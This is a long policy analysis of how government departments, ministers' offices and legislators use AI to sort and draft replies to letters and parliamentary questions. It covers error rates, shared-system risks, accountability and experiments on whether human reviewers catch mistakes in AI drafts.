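A trial of seven people can show very little. The clearest result is for easy letters, where everyone with documents scored higher than everyone without. If documents made no difference and had been assigned at random, this would happen about once in 35 trials. The two groups' scores overlap for difficult letters. Without drafter 3, the mean score for difficult letters written with documents would fall to 21.5, below the mean for the group without them. The drafters also differed in how well they knew AI and the subject, and Templer and Jackson don't say how they assigned people to groups.

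Drafters without documents did worst on the easy letters. A likely reason is that an easy letter often has a correct answer that the ministry has already given to someone else and that Copilot cannot guess. If this is right, the routine letters that look safest to automate depend most on having the right file.

Templer and Jackson give no scores for letters that officials wrote without Copilot, so the results can't show whether its drafts are better or worse than ordinary ones. A draft could also score well overall despite a serious error. Full marks on five criteria and one out of five for accuracy would total 26, the same as drafter 3's easy letter, and Templer and Jackson do not publish separate scores for accuracy. In the group with documents, they judged every easy and moderate draft ready for sign-off, including one that scored 22.

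They also report that Copilot made drafting four to ten times faster, though they call this evidence anecdotal. At that rate, a 30-minute letter would take 3 to 7.5 minutes. This is more believable than the British department's one minute, and if that time includes checking, it is some evidence against Persson's view. Templer and Jackson also conclude that experience with AI is the best predictor of a draft's quality, and they recommend training staff in AI ahead of writing. This conclusion has much less support, because they divided only seven drafters into four types by knowledge of AI and of the subject, an average of fewer than two per type.

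The interviews held before the workshop are in some ways more useful than the scores. Officials found that Copilot could help with a sympathetic tone but was "less good at saying 'no'". Nobody measured this weakness, but it could do harm. A builder who asks the minister to overturn a licensing decision might receive three warm paragraphs, not realise that the minister has refused, and so miss his chance to challenge the decision.

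Officials also said that good source material was hard to find. They could not search the ministry's filing system by subject, and they lacked the final versions of replies that ministers had signed. Workshop drafters with documents therefore had an advantage that many officials lack at their desks. The ministry now plans a "Minimum Operating Kit" for each minister's area of responsibility, with prompts and a library of approved material.

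Its larger plan is for correspondence staff who are not experts in the subject to draft replies with Copilot, then send each draft with the original letter to a specialist for sign-off. Fewer people would handle each letter, and specialists would spend their time checking replies instead of writing them. Including the letter is a sensible precaution, since Ed Davey sometimes got the replies in his nightly box without the letters they answered. But a specialist who already has a finished draft may read the letter mainly to confirm that the draft is adequate.

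Having correspondence staff draft with Copilot could also eventually leave the ministry with fewer specialists who can recognise a wrong answer. Interviewees worried that Copilot would remove an important way for analysts to learn, because a new analyst who drafts a reply has to find out what the policy is and why. Templer and Jackson recommend that any new approach provide for staff development. They also recommend limiting Copilot at first for staff who are new to ministerial letters, which is hard to reconcile with having non-experts draft them.

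They want a person to approve every AI-drafted reply, using a checklist that covers factual accuracy, policy alignment, tone and whether the matter falls within the minister's responsibilities. The workshop's assessors had also marked relevance (whether the reply addressed the writer's concerns) and completeness (whether it addressed all the key points), but the checklist includes neither. A specialist could therefore tick every item and still approve a reply that ignores the builder's question.

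The ministry is working with New Zealand's Government Digital Delivery Agency on a system of AI agents to handle ministerial letters from start to finish. Agents are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The ministry scheduled tests to start in November 2026. Templer and Jackson also propose a review system with several agents. If agents sort, draft and review a letter, the specialist who signs it off might be the first person to read it.

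### Answers to members of parliament

A poor reply to a legislator also weakens parliament's ability to hold the government to account. Sir Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, raised this in the House of Commons in January 2025 after reading that the Treasury had software to match letters with standard responses. He had thought he was corresponding with the Chancellor's civil servants. He asked for an assurance that ministers would at least hear about MPs' letters, even if they did not reply themselves.

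In March he asked the Cabinet Office what assessment it had made of how AI replies would affect MPs' ability to hold governments to account. Oppong-Asare, the minister who answered, accepted that letters help MPs do this, but she had no assessment to give him. She said the implications would "form part of the Government's ongoing considerations".

Ministers have been similarly vague about the use of AI to answer written parliamentary questions. In March 2025 the science department had no specific policy on it, though staff could draft with AI tools, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). Policy officials reviewed each answer and ministers signed it off. In April, Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, gave almost the same reply for the whole government to a member who had asked how much departments used AI for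 this purpose (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). On the same day, she gave an identical reply to a different question, also on Parallel Parliament, about whether AI affected the integrity of the answers. The reply fit the first question reasonably well but left the second open.

Oppong-Asare said in April 2025 that the Cabinet Office did not use AI to answer parliamentary questions but might do so later. It is unclear how far the practice has spread since. In February 2026 Baroness Smith told the Lords that the government did not collect data on the proportion of answers that officials research or draft with AI, according to Parallel Parliament. Later that month another minister said that no single mandatory system counts the government's AI tools, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). A government transparency record describes one related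 tool, Parlex. Ministers' offices use it to search what parliamentarians have said and to prepare for debates, according to DSIT, the science department.

Japan's government has been more open about its plans. Ministers there answer questions in the Diet, the national parliament, from texts that officials prepare. For budget committee days between February and April 2026, officials could start on the last answers at 6:28 p.m. on average and finished the full set at 1:27 a.m., according to a government survey reported in 日本時事新聞's *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援* (2026). In April the digital minister announced that AI would help draft answers to reduce the burden on officials, as *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses* (2026) reported.

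In May, a minister told the upper house that his staff had used Gennai, the government's AI platform, to draft his answer. Staff had then checked the facts and he had given final approval, according to Digital Today. Mizuho Umemura, the legislator who had asked about it, warned against answers becoming formulaic.

*Government AI GENAI*, the Digital Agency's official page for the platform, lists the launch of a dedicated drafting app on 30 October 2026. An earlier agency app only searched past questions and answers, but the new one covers the whole process, according to 日本時事新聞. It first analyses the legislator's question and suggests points for officials to clarify with the questioner. It then searches a library of past answers and prepared questions and answers, and drafts one or more replies for officials to edit. It also predicts follow-up questions and checks for contradictions with earlier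 answers. Officials can export the result to Word and save it in the library for later drafts.

The contradiction check compares a draft with the government's earlier statements, which may be wrong. If an earlier answer was wrong, a correct new one would look like a contradiction, and a tired official might change it to match. Drafting from past answers could also keep a former minister's position in place without the new minister having considered it. British MPs use written questions partly to make a new minister state a position, according to Procedure Committee evidence published by the House of Commons.

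The agency warns that the model may invent facts. It requires officials to compare drafts with the source documents and leaves policy judgements and final wording to them. Yet the app also has a "political judgment" mode, which adjusts a draft to reflect political considerations, according to *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* (2026), a Jiji Press news report. Officials would still make the decision, but they would start from a draft the app had already adjusted.

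So far, the evidence for the app is mostly that officials like it. The agency recruited 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries and agencies to advise on the design, and about 80% of those who answered a survey after trying the prototype said they wanted to use it. The agency plans to study the app's effectiveness and output quality during the autumn session, before full service begins in January 2027. To measure the time saved overall, it would need to subtract the time officials spend checking drafts from the time they save on writing.

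Legislators in Japan have two advantages over letter writers such as the father who wrote about his daughter's school. Officials can ask legislators what they meant before drafting a reply, and the minister has to give the answer in public, where the legislator can question it further.

### Congressional offices

Legislators also answer letters from their constituents. Their offices are separate from the government and usually can't grant or refuse a benefit. But if an office misses an email asking for help, it may never take the case to the department that could fix the problem.

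In the United States, each member of Congress decides how their office uses AI. In an interview in *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026), Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional staff, said that some members have adopted it fully and others have banned it. Both chambers have approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and the House of Representatives has also approved Claude. Wilson said the chambers' IT offices had provided little training because they wanted members to set the limits for their own staff.

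Under a House policy from September 2024, staff may generally use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information or major decisions. They need a manager's approval to generate letters to constituents, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article based on POPVOX's review of the rules. The policy also bars staff from using a constituent's personal information with AI in casework, which means helping people with problems involving government agencies. The Senate advises staff not to enter information that identifies a person into AI tools.

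These rules protect privacy, but they make AI less useful for the letters that matter most. A reply about a bill needs no personal details, but a reply to a veteran whose disability payments have stopped depends on his service record, his diagnosis and what the agency told him, which could identify him even without his name. Because an aide who follows the rules must either write the reply without the chatbot or give it so little information that it can write only a general letter, it is tempting to paste in the whole email.

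Anyone in Congress who broke its rules on AI would probably not be caught, because detection depends largely on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves. Washington Post reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff for an August 2026 article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. Most said they didn't know the rules. A former senior aide to a House Republican described his office's use of AI as "a free-for-all". Offenders could in theory lose access to the tools, lose their jobs or even go to prison, but nobody the reporters asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining anyone. The office that administers the House would not comment on possible enforcement, so there may have been cases they didn't know about.

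In the article's most vivid example, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna copied a chatbot's answer into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill, including a timestamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna defended the aide and said that most staff use AI. The mistake broke no House rule, but it shows that a text can reach the public record without anyone having read its first line. A constituent would notice a similar error in a letter, but might not realise that a machine had drafted a smooth but irrelevant reply.

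Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has its own, stricter rules. Her staff must take training, may not upload constituents' personal information and may not use AI to produce final products such as speeches. The office also carries out unannounced checks, the only active search for violations that the article describes.

### The dispute among British MPs

British MPs argued about the same practice in the summer of 2025, after a train passenger photographed the Labour MP Mike Reader using ChatGPT to refine a reply to a constituent. Reader defended himself in *I use AI as an MP* (2025), an article in The House. He receives more than 500 emails a week, from template campaign messages to complex legal problems, and argued that AI gives MPs more time for the complex work. His office uses a closed system that does not feed data back into the model, and has given it his policies and red lines. He wrote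 that a person always checks and personalises the reply so that it answers the question, and makes the final decision on sending it.

Some of his colleagues doubted that this would save time. Charlotte Nichols, also a Labour MP, said in PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* (2025) that having staff check everything sounded like "more work, not less". Noah Law, another Labour MP, uses ChatGPT for research and finds that the extra checks can make a task take longer. If checking took five minutes per email, the 500 emails in Reader's figures would occupy one person for a full working week. Many of them are copies of the same campaign message, and an office can write one good answer to these and send it to everyone without AI. The emails about legal problems need the most checking. AI probably saves the most time on emails that ask individual questions about the MP's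 known views.

Nichols also called AI casework a data protection "minefield". Reader said he shares no personal data with the tool, but he too was "really worried" about other offices, where many staff lack training. Both sides share this concern but disagree about whether to address it with training or by keeping AI away from casework.

Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative, objected on principle. He said that using ChatGPT to answer constituents "makes a mockery of the role MPs play" and compared it to hiring an overseas call centre. But many MPs already send letters that somebody else wrote. Reader mentioned colleagues whose staff draft every email and send it as if the MP had written it. If constituents can accept that, it isn't clear why a machine's draft should be worse, provided someone reads the constituents' letters carefully.

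A caseworker who has read ten letters about the same fault can tell the MP, who can raise it with a minister. MPs learned about the Horizon prosecutions from constituents in this way. An office keeps this knowledge if it uses AI only to improve the wording of caseworkers' replies, but could lose it if AI also reads the emails, even if an assistant approves every draft.

Mark Sewards, another Labour MP, launched an AI version of himself that answered constituents directly. He had to adjust it and add safeguards after PoliticsHome prompted it to produce some odd responses. Reader, despite his enthusiasm for AI, called it "more of a branding exercise" than a way to help constituents. Nichols feared it would reinforce the idea that MPs are out of touch. She thought MPs were turning to AI because the public expects answers within a day or two and MPs' offices have too few staff. She said the offices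 needed twice as many.

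## How a wrong sort or a wrong sentence spreads

Departments publish few error rates for their letter tools, so estimates of how far a mistake spreads have to rely partly on assumptions. Such estimates can show how many people a modest error rate would affect, but not how many have actually lost a reply.

### What an accuracy figure hides

A yes-or-no classifier can produce a false positive, which is a "yes" that should have been a "no", or a false negative, which is the reverse. The Foreign Office's "No Response Required" model, which was 90% accurate in testing, is meant to flag emails that need no reply. A false positive wrongly dismisses an email, while a false negative only makes an official look at one that could have gone unanswered. For a tool meant to identify people in danger, such as DWP's Vulnerability Scanner, false negatives are the harmful errors.

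An accuracy rate doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. The Foreign Office's mailbox receives 30,540 emails a month, so a model with 90% accuracy sorts 3,054 of them wrongly. If these are all false negatives, staff waste some time on emails that need no answer, but nobody loses a reply. If they are all false positives, the model has marked 3,054 emails that need an answer as needing none.

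For illustration, we can assume that 30% of emails need no reply and that the model missorts 10% of those emails and 10% of the rest. The Foreign Office has published neither the share of emails that need no reply nor the model's error rate.

| | Marked as needing no reply | Marked as needing a reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a reply | 2,138 | 19,240 | 21,378 |
| Needs no reply | 8,246 | 916 | 9,162 |
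| Total | 10,384 | 20,156 | 30,540 |

About a fifth of the emails that the model marks as needing no reply do need one. That is twice the model's 10% error rate, because emails that need a reply outnumber the others, so there are more of them to mark wrongly. This share depends heavily on the assumption that 30% of emails need no reply. If only 10% needed no reply, half of those marked would be mistakes. A developer who tested the same model on equal numbers of each kind would find that only a tenth of those marked were mistakes, and might expect the same in the live mailbox.

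Staff then review the labels. If they catch 80% of the wrong dismissals, about 428 people a month still get no reply, and if they catch half, the number rises to about 1,069. Both catch rates are assumptions too, since the Foreign Office has not published a measured rate.

Clerks who sorted the mail by hand and wrongly dismissed 2% of the emails that needed a reply would also leave 428 people without one, so these numbers don't show that software does worse than people. Nobody has published how often clerks wrongly dismissed emails either, so the Foreign Office can't show from public evidence whether its tool has made wrong dismissals more or less common.

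### One sentence in many letters

A wrong sort usually harms one writer at a time, but a wrong sentence in a shared document can reach everyone who asks about the same subject. The Department for Education expects its drafting tool to handle 800 replies a month. If a brief with an outdated sentence is used for a tenth of them, and the model always includes the sentence and officials never remove it, the sentence reaches 80 people a month. About 20 people will have received it if someone notices within a week, but 960 will have received it after a year.

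Separate drafters might have written different replies. Suppose ten officials had each written eight of those replies from their own knowledge, and two of them had missed the change in policy. Sixteen people would have received the wrong sentence, and an MP who compared two constituents' replies might have noticed the contradiction. When all eighty replies match, there is no contradiction to notice. This comparison makes the old process look better than it was, because the department's officials already copied lines from the same briefs. The main loss is the experienced drafter who knew which line was out of date, and the department keeps even that check if the same person now edits the drafts carefully.

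Researchers call reliance on one shared system "algorithmic monoculture", after farms that grow a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group of decision-makers can choose worse overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each of them alone. They were considering settings such as hiring and lending. The proof doesn't apply directly to government departments, because they don't compete for letter writers as employers compete for applicants.

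When AI systems share components, the same people may lose out everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports that, in tests on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on particular individuals. Sharing a pre-trained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. British departments do share components. The FCDO chose its supplier, CEOX Services, partly because the firm had already built a similar tool for another department. Someone who writes in an unusual way might therefore get the same treatment from both departments.

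The same thing can happen to someone who writes to one department twice. Suppose all 2,138 people whose emails the model wrongly marked resent those emails. A clerk with the same 10% error rate, whose mistakes were unrelated to the model's, would dismiss about 214 of them. The model would probably repeat most of its mistakes because the words would be the same.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the critics have exaggerated the danger. They point out that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. This argument doesn't apply to letters, because a department has no fixed number of replies to give and can judge each email on its own. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when applicants only have to pass a fixed threshold, more of them get through if employers use different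 algorithms.

Their other defence, that a fault is easier to find and remove when every outcome comes from one algorithm, applies much better here. If the policy team corrects the brief, every later draft can use the new sentence, whereas a manager with ten independent drafters has to tell all ten and rely on them to remember. For a department that checks its briefs often, this advantage could easily outweigh the risk of shared error.

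But correcting the brief doesn't help people who already have the wrong letter. The department would have to identify which replies used the sentence and write to those people again. Officials or software can also repeat the error if they draw on old replies for new drafts. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, describe a similar difficulty at the Dutch agencies that pay child benefit and assess income tax. When officials retracted a decision that the system had stored as a code, they sometimes couldn't delete the code and could only add a note that it was wrong. Other agencies used the stored data in their own decisions.

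### How errors drop out of sight

The man who emails the Foreign Office about his brother in a foreign jail never quite asks a question. If the model marks his email as needing no reply and a hurried reviewer agrees, the case closes. The mistake looks like success in the department's figures, because the queue is shorter and no reply is late. If the software assigns themes only to emails that stay open, the count of people worried about prisoners abroad also omits him, and officials who consult it will underestimate that concern. The closed case may then become a precedent. According to the FCDO, its tool looks up previous relevant responses, though the department doesn't say whether these include decisions not to respond.

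A wrong reply can do more direct damage as a precedent, because its text is kept. Once it is in a library like the one behind Japan's drafting app, it can supply the wording for the next reply.

Statisticians call part of this loop the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve. A department learns what an email was really about only if somebody follows it up, just as a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

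*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how a slight bias can become extreme when developers retrain a model on the cases it let through. In the paper's simplest example, put here in terms of lending, every applicant would repay. The model can use only one trait, which 10% of applicants have, and it starts by rating those applicants slightly higher. The lender accepts only that group, all of them repay, and the lender retrains the model on their loans. After one round of retraining, the model favours the trait as strongly as the set-up allows and rates the other 90% as low as it can, although the applicants have not changed.

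The example is deliberately extreme, and the FCDO doesn't describe retraining its language models this way. But a department that judged its triage only by the emails it answered would have the same problem. It would learn that people who ask clear questions need replies, but not that the man with the jailed brother needed one too. The urgency model for Universal Credit messages has a milder form of this problem because it was trained on messages that staff had already flagged.

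Complaints correct some errors better than others. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes automated agencies in which a specialised official looked at a case only if the citizen sent some signal, such as a complaint or an objection. Zouridis and colleagues later found that such agencies expected citizens to report errors and used the reports to improve the data. This works tolerably well for a speeding fine, because the driver gets a bill and has a reason to dispute it. The man who wrote to the Foreign Office has no reply to dispute, so he must first realise that the department has dismissed his email and isn't just slow. If he complains, his complaint may go through the same model.

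If half of the 428 wrongly dismissed writers realised the mistake, a fifth of those complained, and staff recognised half of the complaints as reports of a wrong dismissal, the department would count about 21 complaints a month from a mailbox of more than 30,000 emails. These three rates are invented, but a real department wouldn't know the true ones either, so it couldn't tell whether 21 complaints came from 42 errors or 428. People who receive a wrong sentence are even less likely to complain, because they have no reason to doubt it.

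### Who answers for a misanswered letter

Suppose an official approves an AI-drafted reply to the father who missed the school appeal deadline because he was in hospital. The reply explains only the ordinary process, and the father gives up. Three theories of responsibility help explain who might be accountable.

The oldest is the "problem of many hands": when many people contribute to a result, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Here the policy team wrote the brief, an automation unit built the tool, managers decided how much time to allow for each reply, and an official approved the text. Outside firms contributed too. In DfE's *Correspondence Drafter*, the answer to the question about external suppliers is "No", although the tool runs on OpenAI's model and Microsoft's cloud. Each contributor can truthfully say that the reply would have been fine if someone else had done more.

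Cooper, Laufer and colleagues argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that machine learning makes the problem worse. Developers build on general-purpose models that other companies trained, and it is often unclear who should have checked that a model suited a particular use. Developers can also excuse a mistake as part of any statistical model's error rate. If the department had announced that one draft in ten would miss the point, it could treat the father's reply as normal performance. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms through the components as a solvable technical challenge.

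Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, suggests making the problem of many hands manageable by describing the failure narrowly. No one person in the department caused the father to lose his chance of an appeal, but somebody decided what the admissions brief should cover, and somebody approved a reply that ignored the hospital stay. Ignorance is a weak excuse for a fault so common that a competent official should have expected it, and people often miss deadlines. Thompson would then name an overseer who must monitor the process and fix its design, so that the next investigators know whom to ask. The department's "senior responsible owner" could do this job, but the transparency policy makes that person answerable for the accuracy of the record, a much smaller duty.

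Bovens and Zouridis describe how Dutch student grants moved from officials who knew their applicants to software that decided almost every case. The officials had a lot of discretion to judge each case and sometimes used it badly. The head of the department, for example, refused a grant to a student he had seen arrive by car. Automation ended this, but it also moved discretion to the designers who turned the law into code. Their choices could also be wrong, and an administrative court rejected their reading of the rules on travel expenses.

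On this theory, the reply to the father went wrong before he wrote his email, when developers and policy staff chose which briefs to include and how the search would select passages. Parliament never sees such choices, which is why Bovens and Zouridis wanted it to review them as it reviews rules. They also proposed hardship clauses, which let citizens raise circumstances that the system doesn't cover, such as a hospital stay.

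The theory fits letters imperfectly. Bovens and Zouridis limited it to large agencies that apply detailed rules to thousands of similar cases, and correspondence is more varied. An official at the Department for Education can still rewrite any draft, so the department is closer to what they call a "screen-level" bureaucracy, in which staff decide with a computer's help. Zouridis and colleagues report a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that automation hides the discretion of front-line staff without removing it. This may describe the father's case best, since the official chose to leave the draft alone and nobody can see that choice in the unchanged text.

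*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, news reports concentrated on the operators' mistakes, although the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water they misjudged. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests that this happens because the nearest person's failure to step in is usually the cause that observers can see most easily. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Elish's idea to a nurse whose job is to catch a medical chatbot's errors and who is blamed for missing one.

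The official who approved the father's reply is in a similar position. The department rated the risk of over-reliance as low because a person checks each draft, which makes any bad reply that gets out that person's failure. The blame is fair only if the official had the time, information and authority to do better. An official with five minutes and the full email probably should have noticed the hospital, but one whose managers expected the whole task to take one minute had little chance of catching it.

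Elish's counterexample suggests that the official may escape blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on the manufacturer instead of the technicians. Elish points out that the harm came to light only after months of inquiries, and that the technicians couldn't see the fault. She expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. A misanswered letter is neither sudden nor well publicised, so probably nobody will take the blame. If a newspaper picked up the story, a minister might accept responsibility on the official's behalf. Thompson warns that this ritual usually does the leader little harm and often ends the search for whoever could have prevented the failure.

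### When logs make software easier to check

Defenders of these tools can reply that human judgement is even harder to hold to account. A clerk who puts a letter aside rarely writes down why, and different clerks may apply different standards. "No Response Required" gives a reason and a citation for every email. An auditor can also run an email through the model again with a different name or worse spelling and see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with a clerk's past decision.

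This is a good argument, but it depends on what the department keeps. An automated system can be as opaque as a group of clerks. In the Dutch benefit and tax systems, Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules "virtually untraceable", because developers had added to old software for years and even IT experts couldn't isolate the rules.

For every message, including those that got no reply, the triage log has to contain the original email, the label, the model's stated reason, and the exact version of the model and its instructions. The FCDO notes that Microsoft updates the underlying platform every week, so a test today may not reproduce an earlier decision. The stated reason can suggest where to look, but a language model can produce a plausible reason that did not affect its answer.

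For a drafted reply, the log should record the passages the search fetched, the date of each brief, the first draft and the text that the department sent. Without the passages, nobody can find the 80 people who received an outdated sentence. The sent text is easy to lose with the Department for Education (DfE) tool, because officials copy the draft into a separate email before sending it. DfE mentions a feedback database, and monitoring of processor use, demand and security, but none of these would show whether a reply answered the question.

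The department also needs to record who did the human check, whether they opened the full email, how long they took and what they changed. This would help distinguish a careless reviewer from one with an impossible workload, though staff may reasonably fear that managers will use the record to rush them. Later messages from the same person should be linked to the first, so that a second email about the brother in jail is treated as a sign of a possible error rather than as new business.

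Departments have to keep logs long enough for someone to use them. The Foreign Office's tool deletes its data after 60 days. If the man waits six weeks before he asks his MP for help, and the department then takes 20 working days to answer the MP's letter, the data will be gone before the answer arrives. Keeping every email for years would create its own privacy risk, so a department might keep full records only for emails it closed without a reply, and strictly limit access to them.

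Even a complete log doesn't show which dismissals were wrong. To find them, somebody has to read a random sample of the closed emails in full, ideally without seeing the model's label. Hedden and Raghavan make a related point that a little randomness is often enough to correct systems that stop learning about options they have ignored. On the earlier assumptions, a monthly sample of 200 closed emails would contain about 10 wrong dismissals if reviewers catch 80% of such errors before the emails are closed, and about 23 if they catch half. At five minutes an email, reading the sample would take about 17 hours a month.

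## Experiments on people who check or edit machine output

The British departments that describe their letter tools rely on staff to catch mistakes, but none has published how many mistakes staff catch. Experiments with volunteers, doctors and caseworkers give some idea of what to expect. Only one of these experiments involved letters to politicians, and its designers were not studying errors.

### Answering constituents with GPT-3

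For *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) recruited 120 Americans online who had listed politics as a hobby and asked them to act as legislators' staff. Each answered three emails on subjects such as health insurance, climate change and COVID relief. The emails averaged 97 words and came from open letters that several people had sent to elected officials. Forty participants wrote without help. Another 40 could ask GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, for single sentences and pick from five suggestions. The last 40 could press a button to get a complete draft, which they then edited.

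People who used complete drafts finished all three replies in 8.5 minutes on average, about half the 16.4 minutes taken by people without help. Sentence suggestions saved almost no time (the average was 15.8 minutes), probably because choosing between them took as long as typing.

When people got complete drafts, about 76% of the text in their final replies came from GPT-3, compared with about half when they got sentence suggestions. They sent 31 of the 120 complete drafts unchanged and threw away only two. Someone who gets only sentence suggestions still has to decide what the reply should say, and so has to understand the letter. Sentence suggestions may therefore be safer for difficult letters, though Fu and colleagues didn't test this.

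Sending a draft unchanged is reasonable if the draft is good. In a follow-up, 1,000 other people rated how helpful and reasonable the replies were, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Edited drafts scored 0.69, GPT-3's unedited drafts 0.62 and replies that people wrote alone 0.57. Generic automatic replies that real legislators had sent, the kind many constituents get now, scored 0.24. Editing seems to have improved the drafts, but the raters had no way of knowing whether a reply described a legislator's position correctly.

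The experiment is weak evidence of whether a real caseworker would catch a mistake. The participants earned a flat $5 and would never hear from these constituents again. Fu and colleagues chose general subjects that amateurs could manage, so nobody had to answer, for example, a constituent whose benefit had stopped.

GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models, which make fewer mistakes but still make some when the rules are complicated. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests how well models help people with SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In October 2026 the best model scored 77%.

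### Doctors and faulty drafts

In many American health systems, software drafts replies to patients' online portal messages for doctors to edit. This is close to what a government correspondence unit does, but researchers have studied it much more.

In 2025 Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with it properly, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, according to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

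These figures imply that the doctors caught only 25% to 35% of the errors, and that for each error, four to eight doctors edited the draft but left the error in. A department that treats edits as proof of careful checking could therefore be badly wrong, because an official can improve the greeting and miss a false sentence below it.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, studied how a machine draft changes what a doctor tells a patient. Six cancer specialists in Boston first answered invented patient questions from scratch, then edited replies that GPT-4 had drafted. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies. Doctors writing alone more often told the patient to come in or said what they themselves would do next,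 while GPT-4 more often explained the condition and how to manage it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to express their own.

The doctors also assessed the drafts for safety, with some drafts going to two doctors. In 11 of the 156 assessments the doctor saw a risk of severe harm, and in one a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts had the medical facts right but the urgency of the case wrong.

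The Boston result applies to government letters better than the raw error counts do. The woman whose benefit has stopped needs someone to reopen her case. An official writing alone might look up her file and promise to correct it, but the same official, given a fluent draft explaining the benefit rules, might check that each sentence is true and approve it.

The differences between a clinic and a ministry could raise or lower the catch rate. A doctor can usually open the patient's record, has years of training in the subject and is personally responsible for the advice. An official replies on behalf of a minister and may know neither the writer nor the case. But officials have days to reply and can check a draft against the department's standard lines, while a doctor has no document that settles whether a particular patient's pain is an emergency. Officials may well catch more false statements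 than the doctors did, but there is less reason to expect them to notice that a draft has missed the writer's point.

In ordinary practice, doctors leave many drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, and 80% of messages got no response, so an unused draft was not necessarily a rejected one. In a group of 35 studies covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, pilots in real clinics also found low use, and clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. These clinicians were not approving everything they saw, but noticing one wrong sentence in a good draft is much harder than discarding a useless draft.

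Better models will make the second situation more common. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate drafts without knowing their source. Drafts from two newer systems scored about 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5, against 2.95 for drafts from Epic, a widely used medical records system. The clinicians also thought the newer drafts would need less editing. The study did not establish whether the newer drafts were safe.

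### Caseworkers and officials

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm and others from an expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In a second experiment they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

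People who trust an algorithm no more than an expert may still accept the mistakes of both. Selective adherence is a particular worry for triage. If software wrongly labels an email "offensive", a reviewer may be quicker to agree when the writer's name fits a stereotype. This difference would not show up in the average share of errors that reviewers catch.

Officials rarely report deferring to algorithms. When Thea Snow interviewed front-line staff, most described combining a tool's advice with their own judgement, and some ignored the tool, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *From satisficing to artificing*. Interviews are weak evidence here because people don't know when they have overlooked an error.

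In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits that help people apply for benefits 45 multiple-choice questions each about SNAP's rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere between 53% and 100%. This makes their results less likely to go out of date as models improve.

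On average, caseworkers who worked alone answered 49% of the questions correctly, and those who saw the chatbot's suggestions answered 70%. Gosciak and colleagues also examined 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers without the chatbot got 38% of these right. A correct suggestion raised this by about 35 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by 18. On easy questions, which about 75% of caseworkers could answer alone, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers evidently gave up an answer they would have got right.

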